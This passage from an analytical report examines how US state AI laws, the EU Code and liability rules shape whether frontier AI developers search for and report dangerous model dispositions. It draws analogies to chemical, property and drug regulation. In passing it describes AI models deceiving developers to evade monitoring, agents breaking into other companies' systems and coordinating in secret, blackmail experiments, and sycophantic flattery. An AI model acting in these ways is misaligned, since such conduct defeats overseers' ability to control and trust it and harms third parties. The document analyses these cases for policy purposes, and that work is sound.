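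SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer tests long sessions thoroughly and reports that it found no attempt to disable monitoring, this exception should protect it even if the model later makes such an attempt. If a developer runs no such tests but sincerely announces that its model never interferes with monitoring, it acts in good faith but probably not reasonably. The exception works much like the rule in *Omnicare*.

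### Deception as a reportable incident

California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception, which doesn't require anyone to be hurt, is when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the closest these American laws come to requiring developers to report a disposition itself.

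Deception is not a reportable incident if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exclusion, every test that elicited deception would create an incident, and developers would have a reason to run fewer tests. But the exclusion also means that a developer can find a deceptive disposition in a test and have no incident to report. If the finding is part of an assessment under the framework, it may appear in the summary that the developer publishes when it releases the model.

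The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a borderline case. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so it would most plausibly qualify as deception. OpenAI's agents bypassed controls and coordinated in secret, but it is debatable whether that amounts to deceiving OpenAI. The agents were also taking part in an evaluation, but it was meant to measure hacking skill, so OpenAI would have had difficulty claiming that it was designed to elicit deception.

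The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 went further than California's SB 53, because it would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer can't judge whether a risk is unreasonable without investigating it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. New York's duty to investigate is now much like California's, so a developer with a narrow framework could miss the same disposition in both states.

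Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

### What an Illinois auditor can find

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies much of California's approach, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the framework that developers write themselves and the good-faith exception. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification.

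The auditor must be technically competent and have no financial interest in the developer. The developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the job. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these "audits of frontier AI models", which is a little misleading. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's requirements on frameworks and reports, but the act does not require the auditor to test a model.

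The developer of the model that switches off its monitoring in long sessions may have promised to test such sessions. If it didn't, the auditor should notice that the results are missing and report a deviation, which could expose the disposition before it hurts anyone. If the developer ran every test it had promised, but only a larger search would have revealed the disposition, the auditor can correctly conclude that the developer complied, and the report would look the same if no search could reveal it.

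An evaluator under the EU's Code would be more useful in the second case, because the evaluator has to examine the model's behaviour. But an Illinois auditor also reviews the developer's internal controls in detail, and a model evaluator might never learn that a manager had cancelled half the planned tests. The two reviews find different failures, and a developer subject to both laws will need both.

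In Illinois, staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents must also be able to report serious dangers anonymously. A large developer must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom the report accuses. An engineer's report of a concern about long coding sessions could therefore become evidence that the board knew about it.

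A large developer that breaks its own framework or skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for a company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI, which may worry more about bad publicity from a critical audit report.

### When the reporting clocks start

How long a developer has to report a critical safety incident depends on the length of the deadline and the event that starts it. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred.

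New York also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to Wilson Sonsini's comparison with Illinois. Under the 2025 bill, that period began when a developer learned of an incident or of facts that would support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. When Governor Hochul signed the bill, her office said the period runs from when the developer determines that an incident occurred, which could be considerably later.

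The EU's Code sets different deadlines for the first report, depending on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, including mental health, or to property, the environment or fundamental rights.

These periods start when the developer learns of its model's involvement or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The Code covers many ordinary harms that the American laws do not. If a developer has good reason to suspect that its chatbot contributed to one person's suicide, it must report this to the AI Office within ten days. The same death would probably not be a critical safety incident in California or Illinois, because the model hadn't escaped anyone's control.

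Suppose a model deceives its developer and breaks into another company's computers, and the incident qualifies under all four laws. An automated monitor flags the transcript on 1 March. An engineer reads it on 4 March and concludes that a break-in probably happened. The developer confirms it on 15 March. A report would be due by 7 March in Illinois and by 9 March under the EU's Code. In New York, it would be due by 7 March under the bill's wording or by 18 March under the governor's description. In California, it would be due by 19 March if the engineer's conclusion counts as discovery, or by 30 March if only confirmation does.

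Illinois's wording seems the best of these for dealing with a developer that delays. The deadline applies only once the developer has learned the facts, but the developer can't postpone it by declining to draw the obvious conclusion from them.

If nobody opens the flag until June, however, the reporting deadlines in the American laws and the Code probably don't start running before then, because words such as "discovering", "learning" and "aware" suggest that a person has to notice something. A rule like the CPSC's, which allows ten days to investigate, would not let a developer wait that long. Even without such a rule, a developer that ignored its flags for three months might have broken its monitoring duties under the Code, or the procedures for identifying incidents it promised in its American framework.

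## Do duties to report discourage companies from looking?

Most deadlines for reporting an AI incident start when somebody at the company learns of it. Colorado's new act requires developers to disclose only the risks they know about, and a jury may award punitive damages against a company that knew its product was dangerous. A developer that doesn't look for dangers avoids much of this. Economists and lawyers have argued for decades that a duty to report can backfire, because a company may prefer not to learn what it would have to disclose.

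The argument that reporting duties discourage looking applies to dispositions that a search could find, even if only with a very expensive test. If no existing method could find a disposition, a developer can't miss it on purpose, although the developer may spend less on inventing better methods.

### A $5 million search

Suppose a developer could spend $5 million searching a model for one kind of dangerous disposition before releasing it. There is a 2% chance that the model has the disposition, and if it does, the search finds it 60% of the time, so the chance of a finding is 1.2%. If the search finds the disposition, the developer retrains the model and launches it late, which costs $400 million. If the developer releases a model with the disposition, there is a 10% chance that it causes $10 billion of harm.

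On these invented numbers, somebody should run the search. A model with the disposition does $1 billion of harm on average. The search prevents that harm 1.2% of the time, so it averts $12 million of expected harm. It costs the developer $9.8 million, which is $5 million for the search and an average of $4.8 million for delay.

Whether the developer will run the test depends on when the law makes the developer pay for the harm. The table assumes that the developer delays the model's release if it finds the disposition.

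| When the developer pays for harm | Expected cost without the search | Expected cost with the search | Does it search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if it knew of the disposition | $0 | $9.8 million | No |
| Always | $20 million | $17.8 million | Yes |
| Always, but it has only $2 billion | $4 million | $11.4 million | No |
| If a reasonable search would have prevented the harm | $12 million | $9.8 million | Yes |

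If only actual knowledge creates liability, a developer that finds the disposition will delay the model, because delay costs $400 million and releasing it would mean expected damages of $1 billion. A developer that never finds it bears neither cost. Searching therefore costs the developer $5 million and adds a 1.2% chance of losing another $400 million to delay. It would refuse the search even if someone else paid for it. A 2% suspicion is also far too weak to count as wilful blindness.

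Under full strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm its model does, regardless of what it knew. It expects to pay $20 million in damages if it doesn't search. If it does, it expects to pay $8 million in damages for the cases the search misses, plus the $9.8 million, so searching saves it $2.2 million.

This no longer holds if the developer has only $2 billion. It can't pay more than that after a disaster, so the search saves it $2.4 million in expected damages instead of $12 million. The search would pay for itself only if the developer had at least about $8.2 billion. The developer would also have little reason to act on a finding, since releasing the model anyway would expose it to only $200 million in expected damages, half the cost of the delay. The largest developers can pay far more than $2 billion, but they face the same problem if the possible harm is large enough.

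Negligence law can restore the incentive to search. A reasonable developer would run this search, because it averts more harm than it costs. A developer that skips it owes compensation for the harm it would have prevented, which is $12 million on average. A developer that runs it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, even if the search misses the disposition. But the injured people have to prove what the skipped search would have found. If they can do this in fewer than about 82% of cases, the expected damages fall below $9.8 million and the developer is better off not searching. That rate would be hard to reach for people who start with none of the developer's records.

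The answers depend on the numbers. If the search found the disposition only 40% of the time, it would avert $8 million of harm but cost $8.2 million, so even a perfectly public-spirited developer could skip it.

### When customers believe silence

In this example, the developer cares only about damages and delay. Economists have focused more on how much customers will pay for a product when the seller says nothing about its risks.

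In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) reached a conclusion they considered paradoxical. In their model, a seller will test its product and disclose the result if disclosure is voluntary, but might not if the law makes disclosure mandatory.

For example, suppose half of all chatbots are safe and worth $100 to a customer, the other half are dangerous and worth $40, and a test costing a few dollars can tell them apart. If disclosure is voluntary, customers will suspect that a silent seller has tested its chatbot and got a bad result. They will pay a silent seller only $40, so every seller tests, and those with safe chatbots publish the result. If disclosure is mandatory and customers trust companies to obey the law, they will assume that a silent seller hasn't tested and will pay the average, $70. A seller that tests gets $100 half the time and $40 the other half,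 which also averages $70, so it has no reason to pay for the test.

The customers in this story have to be very suspicious of silence, but they have less reason to be if testing is expensive, because a silent firm may have decided not to pay for it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models this possibility. Each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product does, at a cost that varies from firm to firm. Customers know the average harm from such products, but they can't see whether a particular firm has looked.

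For example, suppose that products do anywhere from $0 to $100 of harm, with every amount equally likely, and that half of all firms have tested their products. If disclosure is voluntary, customers expect a silent firm's product to do about $59 of harm. Firms that know their product does less than that say so, and firms that know it does more keep quiet. A firm that knows its product does $90 of harm can hide among the firms that never tested. If disclosure is mandatory, that firm must reveal its result, and customers expect an untested product to do $50 of harm.

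Testing is therefore more attractive under the voluntary rule, because a firm can conceal a bad result and because a firm that doesn't test looks worse than it would under the mandatory rule. Customers estimate its harm at $59 instead of $50. More firms test, but customers see fewer of the bad results. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society overall, and they found no simple way to describe when each is better.

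Their model supports secrecy less than it first seems to. When a voluntary rule leads more firms to test, the public benefit in the model comes from the good news that these firms publish. People about to buy a dangerous product get no warning, and warnings matter most for latent dispositions.

However, the model also understates the case for secrecy, because its firms choose how carefully to make their products before they learn the risk and so can't use a bad result to make the products safer. An AI developer can retrain a system or postpone its release. If the developer privately finds and fixes a disposition that it would otherwise never have looked for, users are better off even though nobody told them. In addition, some of the people an AI system could harm are not its customers, so their fears don't lower its price under either rule.

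Polinsky and Shavell also expect firms to test too little under mandatory disclosure, because a firm gets only part of the benefit of informing its customers. If demand is linear, the information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. The firm would then pay at most $1 million for a test worth $2 million to society.

A mandatory disclosure rule would do no damage if the government could make every firm do the right amount of testing. But regulators rarely know enough to do this, and existing testing rules are often narrow. For instance, American bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one.

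Strict liability changes the results because customers who will be compensated for any harm stop caring about the risk, so mandatory disclosure doesn't affect sales. The firm still wants to know the risk because it has to set a price that covers its future damages. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) had already found that strict liability gives people who might cause accidents the right incentive to learn about the danger, assuming they can pay for the harm.

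Polinsky and Shavell find that negligence liability does nothing to restore the incentive to test, which seems to contradict the $5 million example. They reach this result because the court in their model examines only how carefully the firm manufactured the product. Firms meet that standard and pay no damages, so knowing more wouldn't help them in court. In the example, the court treats the failure to search as careless. Negligence liability therefore restores the incentive only if judges and juries ask whether the company should have looked, as the American rule on reasonable testing requires.

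Another of these models gives more support to disclosure duties. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) distinguishes information that creates value from information that merely gives one side advance knowledge. Under voluntary disclosure, people spend too much on acquiring information. He concludes that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers, but that buyers may need to be free not to disclose. An oil company, for example, might not survey a farmer's land if it had to tell him about any oil it found before making an offer. AI developers are sellers, so on this analysis the law should require them to disclose.

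A later article, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, points out that this favourable result assumes the seller and the buyer are equally well informed before anyone investigates. Owners often know more about what they are selling, and in that case mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome. An AI developer knows more than its customers before it runs a search, because it knows how it trained the model and whether its expert testers felt uneasy. If it is more worried than its customers are, it has more to lose from a test whose result it must publish. Customers who understood this would treat the lack of a test as a bad sign, which would push the developer back towards testing, but few customers know which tests a developer skipped.

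All of this also depends on enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can, at least sometimes, find out whether a firm has information about its product's risk. If the state never can, a company can test freely and hide what it finds, whatever the law requires.

### What happened with chemicals

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a US law from 1976, requires a chemical company to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if the company obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that one of its chemicals presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The act didn't generally require companies to test a chemical before selling it, so a company with no toxicity data had little to report.

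In 1998 the EPA reviewed the public data on nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts of more than a million pounds a year. It found no basic toxicity data for 43% of them, and a full set of basic tests for only 7%. The full set cost roughly $200,000 per chemical, a small expense for a chemical sold in such large quantities.

These figures fit the theory, but they don't show that the duty to report caused the gap. Companies may instead have skipped the tests because they cost money and no law required them. The EPA also counted only public data, so some companies may have tested their chemicals without publishing the results.

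In 1991 the EPA launched a compliance audit programme that invited companies to search their files for studies they should have reported under section 8(e). It set fixed penalties for late reports and limited the total to $1 million per company. Companies handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports. The number probably overstates how much they had wrongly withheld, because a company that had reached the limit could add doubtful studies without a further penalty. Even so, the programme counts against the theory that a duty to report stops companies from looking, since these companies had looked and then not told the EPA what they found.

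The same is true of DuPont. The EPA accused it of failing to report what it knew about PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon. DuPont had evidence from 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her unborn child. In 2005 it agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. The EPA called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under a federal environmental law.

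A company that can keep a finding quiet for twenty years and then pay $16.5 million has little reason to avoid the finding, though other companies could read the case as a reason never to take the blood sample. A weakly enforced duty to report may therefore discourage less searching than a strict one, while also producing fewer reports.

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner puts much of the blame on another rule, which requires a person who sues over a toxic product to prove that it caused her illness. If nobody has studied whether the chemical causes cancer, she usually can't. A manufacturer that runs the study may be producing evidence against itself, so it can be better off not knowing, even if it has no duty to report what it finds.

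The missing data could therefore result from the reporting duty, the rule on proving causation, the lack of a general testing requirement, or some mixture. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare similar chemicals under different rules, or testing rates before and after a change in the law. The EPA's count, the audit programme and the DuPont settlement don't allow either comparison.

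### Ramakrishnan's argument about AI developers

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) makes an argument like Wagner's about AI. He spends most of the article defending negligence as the best form of liability for AI developers, but he thinks the threat of being sued, under any rule, discourages them from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models.

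He accepts that the market itself discourages companies from looking for dangers, since a company that finds one may lose customers or attract unwelcome attention. The risk of lawsuits discourages them further. A developer can use its test records to show that it took reasonable care, but the same records may help a plaintiff prove that the model can cause the kind of injury at issue and that the developer knew it could. Proof that the developer knew can lead to punitive damages.

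Ramakrishnan finds this more disturbing for AI than for other products. Nobody yet understands some of the worst risks, and most of the people who could discover what a new model might do work for the company that made it. If developers stop looking, very few outsiders can look instead. He adds that regulators often push makers of other dangerous products to test them, but that AI developers don't face this pressure.

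That last contrast is overstated, because the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require some investigation. His point still partly holds in the United States, where developers largely choose their own tests. One of his examples of a law that gives other manufacturers a reason to test is the Toxic Substances Control Act, but the EPA's 1998 findings cast some doubt on how well it does so.

Strict liability would make the developer in the $5 million example search, but Ramakrishnan considers it a partial cure at most. Even under strict liability, a jury that learns the company knew of a danger is likely to award more for pain and suffering, and it may add punitive damages. Suppose that one search in ten turns up something ambiguous, and that the worried emails that follow add $30 million to the cost of later lawsuits. The expected cost of searching then rises by $3 million, which is more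 than the $2.2 million the developer stood to save by searching.

He also thinks strict liability could make some evidence more damaging to a developer. Suppose a developer must decide whether to publish a model's weights. If it keeps the model on its own servers, its logs can show that a criminal used the model for a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights, the victims will often be unable to prove which model the criminal used. A developer that fears such proof therefore has more reason to publish the weights, even though that is riskier. Strict liability also removes a deterrent that exists under negligence, where a jury could hold the risky release against the developer.

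Another of his arguments concerns harms that exceed a company's assets. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk of catastrophe, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. The comprehensive programme is easily the best for society, since it reduces the expected harm from $2 billion under the basic programme to $200 million. But under strict liability the developer will choose the basic programme, because it can lose no more than its $5 billion. Including that possible loss, its expected cost is $60 million with the basic programme, $75 million with the advanced one and $205 million with the comprehensive one.

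Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better, because a developer that takes more care has a better chance of escaping liability altogether. In his own example, though, a developer with the basic programme expects to lose only $50 million to lawsuits. Escaping liability would therefore justify spending an extra $40 million on the advanced programme, if juries accepted that as reasonable care, but not an extra $190 million on the comprehensive one. For the same reason, the developer with $2 billion in the earlier example wouldn't run the $5 million search under negligence either.

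Ramakrishnan uses economic reasoning and the history of lawsuits over toxic substances to argue that liability discourages AI developers from investigating. His argument would be stronger with an example of an AI developer that dropped a test on its lawyers' advice, though such advice would normally be confidential. He concedes that narrow self-interest doesn't explain everything these companies do, but thinks it would be just as unwise to assume that they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers. That seems right, but it leaves open how much liability discourages them from investigating.

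### Reasons to look anyway

Testing can also help a company defend itself in court. When the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, the company answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for users' mental health, and that the model had passed. In every case Ramakrishnan found about a model's misaligned behaviour, the developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions rather than arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour. A company that ran no tests would struggle to show that it took reasonable precautions. Lawyers for the families also use missing tests against OpenAI, alleging that it squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a single week.

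So a developer that expects to be sued has a reason to test, but mainly to run tests that its model will pass. A hundred short evaluations with good scores would help its defence more in court than one deep search with a worrying result. The developer may then miss dispositions that take more effort to find, because its lawyers may consider the easier tests sufficient.

Developers do look for and publish evidence that makes them look bad, which they wouldn't do if they cared only about minimising what they knew. Anthropic published its blackmail experiments and disclosed four break-ins by its models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Google revealed that Gemini hacked three companies during testing in May. The same article cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are looking into tens of thousands of incidents in which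 models behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument, but it gives less reassurance that developers will search before release. Anthropic announced its first three break-ins nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face, when every developer had an obvious reason to check its own records. The break-ins involved other organisations, which might have discovered them independently. Publishing an experiment in which a model behaves badly under artificial conditions also does a developer much less harm than finding a disposition that delays a launch by months. Outsiders see only the searches that developers choose to describe. If a company decided against a search because of what it might find, there would be no result to publish and perhaps no record of the decision.

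Testing also has commercial value, because customers don't want a model that deletes their files. Suppose the $5 million search would turn up ordinary faults as well as the dangerous disposition. The duty to report changes the developer's decision only if fixing those faults is worth between $5 million and $9.8 million to it. Below that range, the developer won't pay for the search even if it could ignore a dangerous finding. Above it, the developer will search even if it must report the disposition and delay the model. The range widens as findings get more expensive, so the duty should discourage searching most just before an important launch.

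Developers also have a much stronger commercial motive to look for common faults than for those that cause rare disasters. If a disposition annoyed customers so much that it always cost the developer $1 billion in sales, the search would save an average of $12 million, and the developer would run it without any legal incentive. If the developer lost sales only after a disaster, which happens in one case out of ten, the loss would have to exceed about $8 billion for the search to be commercially worthwhile.

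Sometimes customers even like the disposition, as some did with GPT-4o's flattery, and then the commercial motive favours releasing the model.

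## How do other laws make companies investigate?

Like AI developers, sellers of houses, land, chemicals and drugs can benefit from ignorance about what they sell. Courts and legislatures have found several ways to make someone investigate.

### House sales in California

In 1976 Leticia Easton bought a house in Diablo, California, for $170,000. The ground soon began to slide because part of the property stood on badly compacted fill. Some experts thought the damaged property was worth as little as $20,000. The sellers had repaired earlier slides and told nobody. Their brokers didn't know about the slides, but they had seen netting on a slope and an uneven guest house floor and hadn't asked for a soil test.

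In *Easton v. Strassburger*, the brokerage firm argued that it had to disclose only the defects it knew about. Kline (1984), writing for the appeals court, answered that this rule would leave a broker "shielded by his ignorance" and give him a reason not to inspect carefully. The court held that a broker must make a reasonably competent and diligent inspection and tell the buyer everything important that it would reveal. The jury had assigned the firm 5% of the fault, or $9,850 of the $197,000 in damages, but the firm could have had to pay the full amount, according to the Contra Costa County Bar Association's forty-year retrospective, *Easton v. Strassburger*.

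Brokers feared that only an engineer's report would protect them from such claims, and they asked the legislature for help. In California's *Civil Code § 2079.12*, the legislature complained that the court's imprecise terms had confused brokers and led insurers to change their coverage. It therefore spelled out the duty in *Civil Code § 2079*, which requires a "visual inspection" of homes with one to four units. *Civil Code § 2079.3* excludes inaccessible areas, land off the site and public records. The California Association of Realtors' *The Real Estate Licensee’s Duty to Inspect Residential Property* (2017) tells agents to look for red flags such as cracks, stains and hillside netting, but says they need not climb onto the roof.

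The legislature said it was only making the ruling precise. That is hard to reconcile with the ruling itself, in which the court accepted that a diligent inspection includes "something more than a casual visual inspection". Under the statute, a broker who sees the netting must mention it but doesn't have to drill into the slope. The duty covers defects that nobody has bothered to look for, but mostly not those that take real effort to find.

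Brokers bear the cost of the inspection and in return avoid liability for negligence. To keep that liability insurable, California's *Insurance Code § 11589.5* (1985) bars insurers from excluding this duty from a broker's coverage.

The bar association thinks a 1985 law, another part of the legislature's response, may have mattered more than the court's decision. The law requires sellers to fill in a detailed form about the condition of the house, and many of the questions are risky to answer without a professional inspection. The association says the form created an industry of home inspectors. It gives no figures on how many more defects they find, but its account is plausible, because sellers can meet a general duty to disclose with a vague warning more easily than they can answer a specific question with one.

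### Lead paint

The federal lead paint rule, issued jointly by the federal environmental and housing agencies (EPA and HUD, 1996), doesn't require sellers or landlords to test for lead. For most homes built before 1978, they must disclose any lead paint they know of and hand over any reports about it. According to the Los Angeles Times, a seller who doesn't know whether the paint contains lead need only say so.

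A seller who pays for a test and finds lead has to disclose it, but one who never tested can truthfully write "unknown". The rule leaves testing to the buyer, who has ten days to do it at their own expense and can waive this right in writing. Tenants don't get the ten days. According to EPA's *Real Estate Disclosures about Potential Lead Hazards*, they can ask the landlord for an inspection, but the landlord may refuse.

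The lead paint rule does give landlords one reason to test, because it exempts a rented home if a certified inspector finds no lead paint there. This mainly encourages testing by landlords who expect to qualify, so it does little for tenants whose landlords expect the inspector to find lead.

Sellers must also give buyers a general warning about lead, which is more useful than most such warnings. The EPA estimated that about three-quarters of homes built before 1978 contain some lead paint, so a buyer who reads "unknown" should assume the house probably has it. A customer would learn much less from a similar notice about rare AI dispositions, because nobody knows what share of models have them.

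Leaving the search to the buyer also works only if the buyer can do it. A house buyer can hire an inspector to test every wall, but most of an AI developer's customers can only send the model prompts. In the auditing experiment, the only team that failed to find the hidden objective had this kind of access.

### Contaminated land

Under a 1980 US law known as Superfund, the owner of contaminated land may have to pay to clean it up even if someone else polluted it decades earlier. A buyer can plead ignorance only if they made "all appropriate inquiries" before the purchase. EPA's *Standards and Practices for All Appropriate Inquiries* (2005) defines that phrase through a detailed list of tasks.

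The current version of the list is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Innocent Landowners, Standards for Conducting All Appropriate Inquiries* (2005). The buyer hires an environmental professional, for example a licensed engineer with three years of relevant experience. The professional visits the site, interviews the current owner and normally searches historical records back to the first use of the land. The professional also checks government records, including those on priority clean-up sites within a mile and leaking storage tanks within half a mile. The buyer must also consider whether the price is suspiciously low and, if so, whether contamination explains it.

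The buyer has to search only for information that is publicly available, can be obtained within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, and is practical to review. The buyer does not have to take soil samples. The search usually costs the buyer a few thousand dollars, which is little compared with the cost of cleaning up a polluted factory site.

The professional must report any "data gap", meaning required information that nobody could get despite trying in good faith, and comment on how much it matters. If a former dry cleaner's records burned, the professional must state that they are missing and whether an opinion is still possible without them, rather than simply report that the search found no problem.

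This rule is unusual because a buyer can keep its protection even after a bad result. Besides the defence for innocent owners, US law has one for a "bona fide prospective purchaser". Martin (2011), in *Are You Sure Your Client Is a BFPP?*, describes it as allowing people to buy contaminated land knowingly. A buyer that finds solvents in the ground can negotiate a lower price, complete the purchase and still avoid paying for the old pollution. The developer in the $5 million example had no such option, because finding the disposition meant a delay costing $400 million.

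The buyer must deal with what it finds. Ashley II bought part of a former fertiliser site in Charleston, South Carolina, and claimed this defence. According to Taft's *Bona Fide Prospective Purchaser Defense Rejected By Fourth Circuit*, the buyer must prove all eight of the defence's criteria. Ashley lost in 2013 because it hadn't taken appropriate care of the site. The South Carolina Law Review's *PCS Nitrogen Inc. v. Ashley II of Charleston LLC* reports that Ashley's own expert thought it should have filled some contaminated pits a year earlier.

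The inquiry rule makes buyers search, but it doesn't itself require them to tell others what they find. If a buyer discovers the solvents and decides not to buy, the next buyer may have to discover them again, unless some other law requires a notice.

Some evidence also suggests that people search carelessly when nobody checks their work. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Must Implement Controls to Ensure Proper Investigations Are Conducted at Brownfields Sites* (2011) examined 35 inquiry reports from projects that had received federal grants. None contained all the required documentation. The EPA hadn't been reviewing the reports and had relied on the professionals to certify their own work. An article in the trade magazine C+S Engineer, *EPA finds 100 percent noncompliance rate in phase one environmental site-assessment reports*, overstates the problem, because the inspectors were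 counting missing documentation rather than pollution that the reports had failed to identify, but a reader still can't rely on a report that leaves out its data gaps.

### Chemicals in the European Union

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, requires data even if nobody suspects a danger. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit information on its properties. Under the law's principle of "no data, no market", a company without that information can't legally sell the substance, whereas the US act of 1976 often allowed it to.

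How much the company must investigate depends mainly on the amount of the substance, with thresholds at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. At the lowest level, it needs basic physical data and a few quick toxicity tests. From 10 tonnes, the standard list includes a 28-day study in animals, and from 100 tonnes it adds a 90-day study and a study of effects on unborn offspring. Companies that register the same substance share the animal data and the cost, so they don't repeat experiments.

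Volume is a crude measure of danger, since a small amount of one substance can be more dangerous than a large amount of another. But the company knows its tonnage before it starts, so it doesn't have to guess what a judge will later consider reasonable.

In practice, companies can submit weak data and still reach the market. ECHA checks every new file for completeness, but this check doesn't cover data quality. The law originally required the agency to examine only 5% of files in depth, and the European Commission raised this to 20% in 2020. Companies may also replace a test with an argument, for example that a similar chemical has already proved harmless, and a poor argument can go unnoticed for years.

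In 2018 ECHA reported that about three-quarters of the files it examined that year lacked required safety information. The agency had picked files that worried it, so the figure exaggerates the problem. German federal agencies screened the files on high-volume chemicals more systematically and found that about a third broke the rules. Even a third is a lot for a law whose central idea is that companies can't sell chemicals without safety data.

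A fixed list of tests also misses whatever isn't on it. The original REACH list had no dedicated set of tests for endocrine disruption (interference with the body's hormones), so a company could complete every standard test and learn little about it. Similarly, OpenAI's evaluations of the GPT-4o update didn't include flattery.

### Drugs already on the market

A US drug company must run clinical trials, often on a few thousand people, before it can sell a new drug. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, or 1,000 cases among a million patients. Some dangers will therefore appear only after approval.

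Section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2007, lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) order the manufacturer to keep looking, at its own expense. The FDA can do so for three purposes:

- to assess a known serious risk, for example to learn how often a drug that harms the liver does so
- to assess signals of a serious risk, such as a cluster of heart attacks among patients that may be a coincidence
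- to identify an unexpected serious risk, if available data indicate the potential for one.

The last purpose comes closest to a search for latent dispositions, but the FDA still needs evidence to invoke it. The agency might order a search for heart damage if a closely related drug had caused it, even though no patient taking the new drug had yet fallen ill, but it couldn't order one merely because any new drug might have unexpected effects.

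The FDA must also choose the least demanding method that will work. It can't require a study if doctors' reports and its own monitoring would be enough, and it can't require a clinical trial if a study of existing patients would answer the question. A manufacturer that ignores the order faces penalties and may no longer be able to sell the drug legally.

These investigations can take years and involve tens of thousands of patients. In 2011 the FDA ordered trials of long-acting beta-agonists, a group of asthma drugs, to find out whether they caused serious harm when patients took them with an inhaled steroid. Four trials with about 41,000 patients found no significant increase in serious asthma-related problems. In December 2017, more than six years after ordering the trials, the FDA removed its strongest warning from products that combine the two drugs.

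Many studies finish late or never begin. Woloshin and colleagues, in *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (2017), followed 614 studies that the FDA required or companies promised in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, the companies had completed about half and hadn't started about a fifth. Some delays aren't the companies' fault, because patients have little reason to join a trial of a drug their doctor can already prescribe. But a company earns money from the drug while the study is unfinished, and under the original scale, penalties were capped at $10 million in a single proceeding, an amount a best-selling drug can bring in within a day or two.

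### Discounts for confession

The EPA's Audit Policy, adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000, offers lower penalties to companies that find, report and fix their own violations of environmental law. It doesn't require them to look for violations. FindLaw's *Failure to Disclose Lead-Based Paint Hazards in Residential Housing* cites the policy when discussing penalties under the lead-paint rule.

An EPA penalty normally has two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one that takes away what the company saved by breaking the law. For example, a factory might have saved $50,000 by not installing a filter and face another $200,000 for the seriousness of the violation. If the EPA discovers the violation first, the factory pays $250,000. If the factory finds it through a systematic audit and meets the policy's other conditions, the EPA drops the $200,000 but can still collect the $50,000.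 If the factory instead finds it by chance, the EPA drops only 75% of the $200,000, which brings the total to $100,000.

The company must normally report within 21 days of having an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, so it can't wait until it is certain. It gets no discount for repeated violations, violations that caused serious actual harm, or violations it found through monitoring that the law already required. Because the policy rewards only voluntary searches, a government that makes a search compulsory can no longer reward it this way.

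The discount works only if the company fears that somebody else will find the violation. Ignoring the cost of the filter, the factory would have to pay $50,000 if it confessed. Silence would cost less on average unless the EPA had at least a 20% chance of catching it. Consistent with this, Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them.

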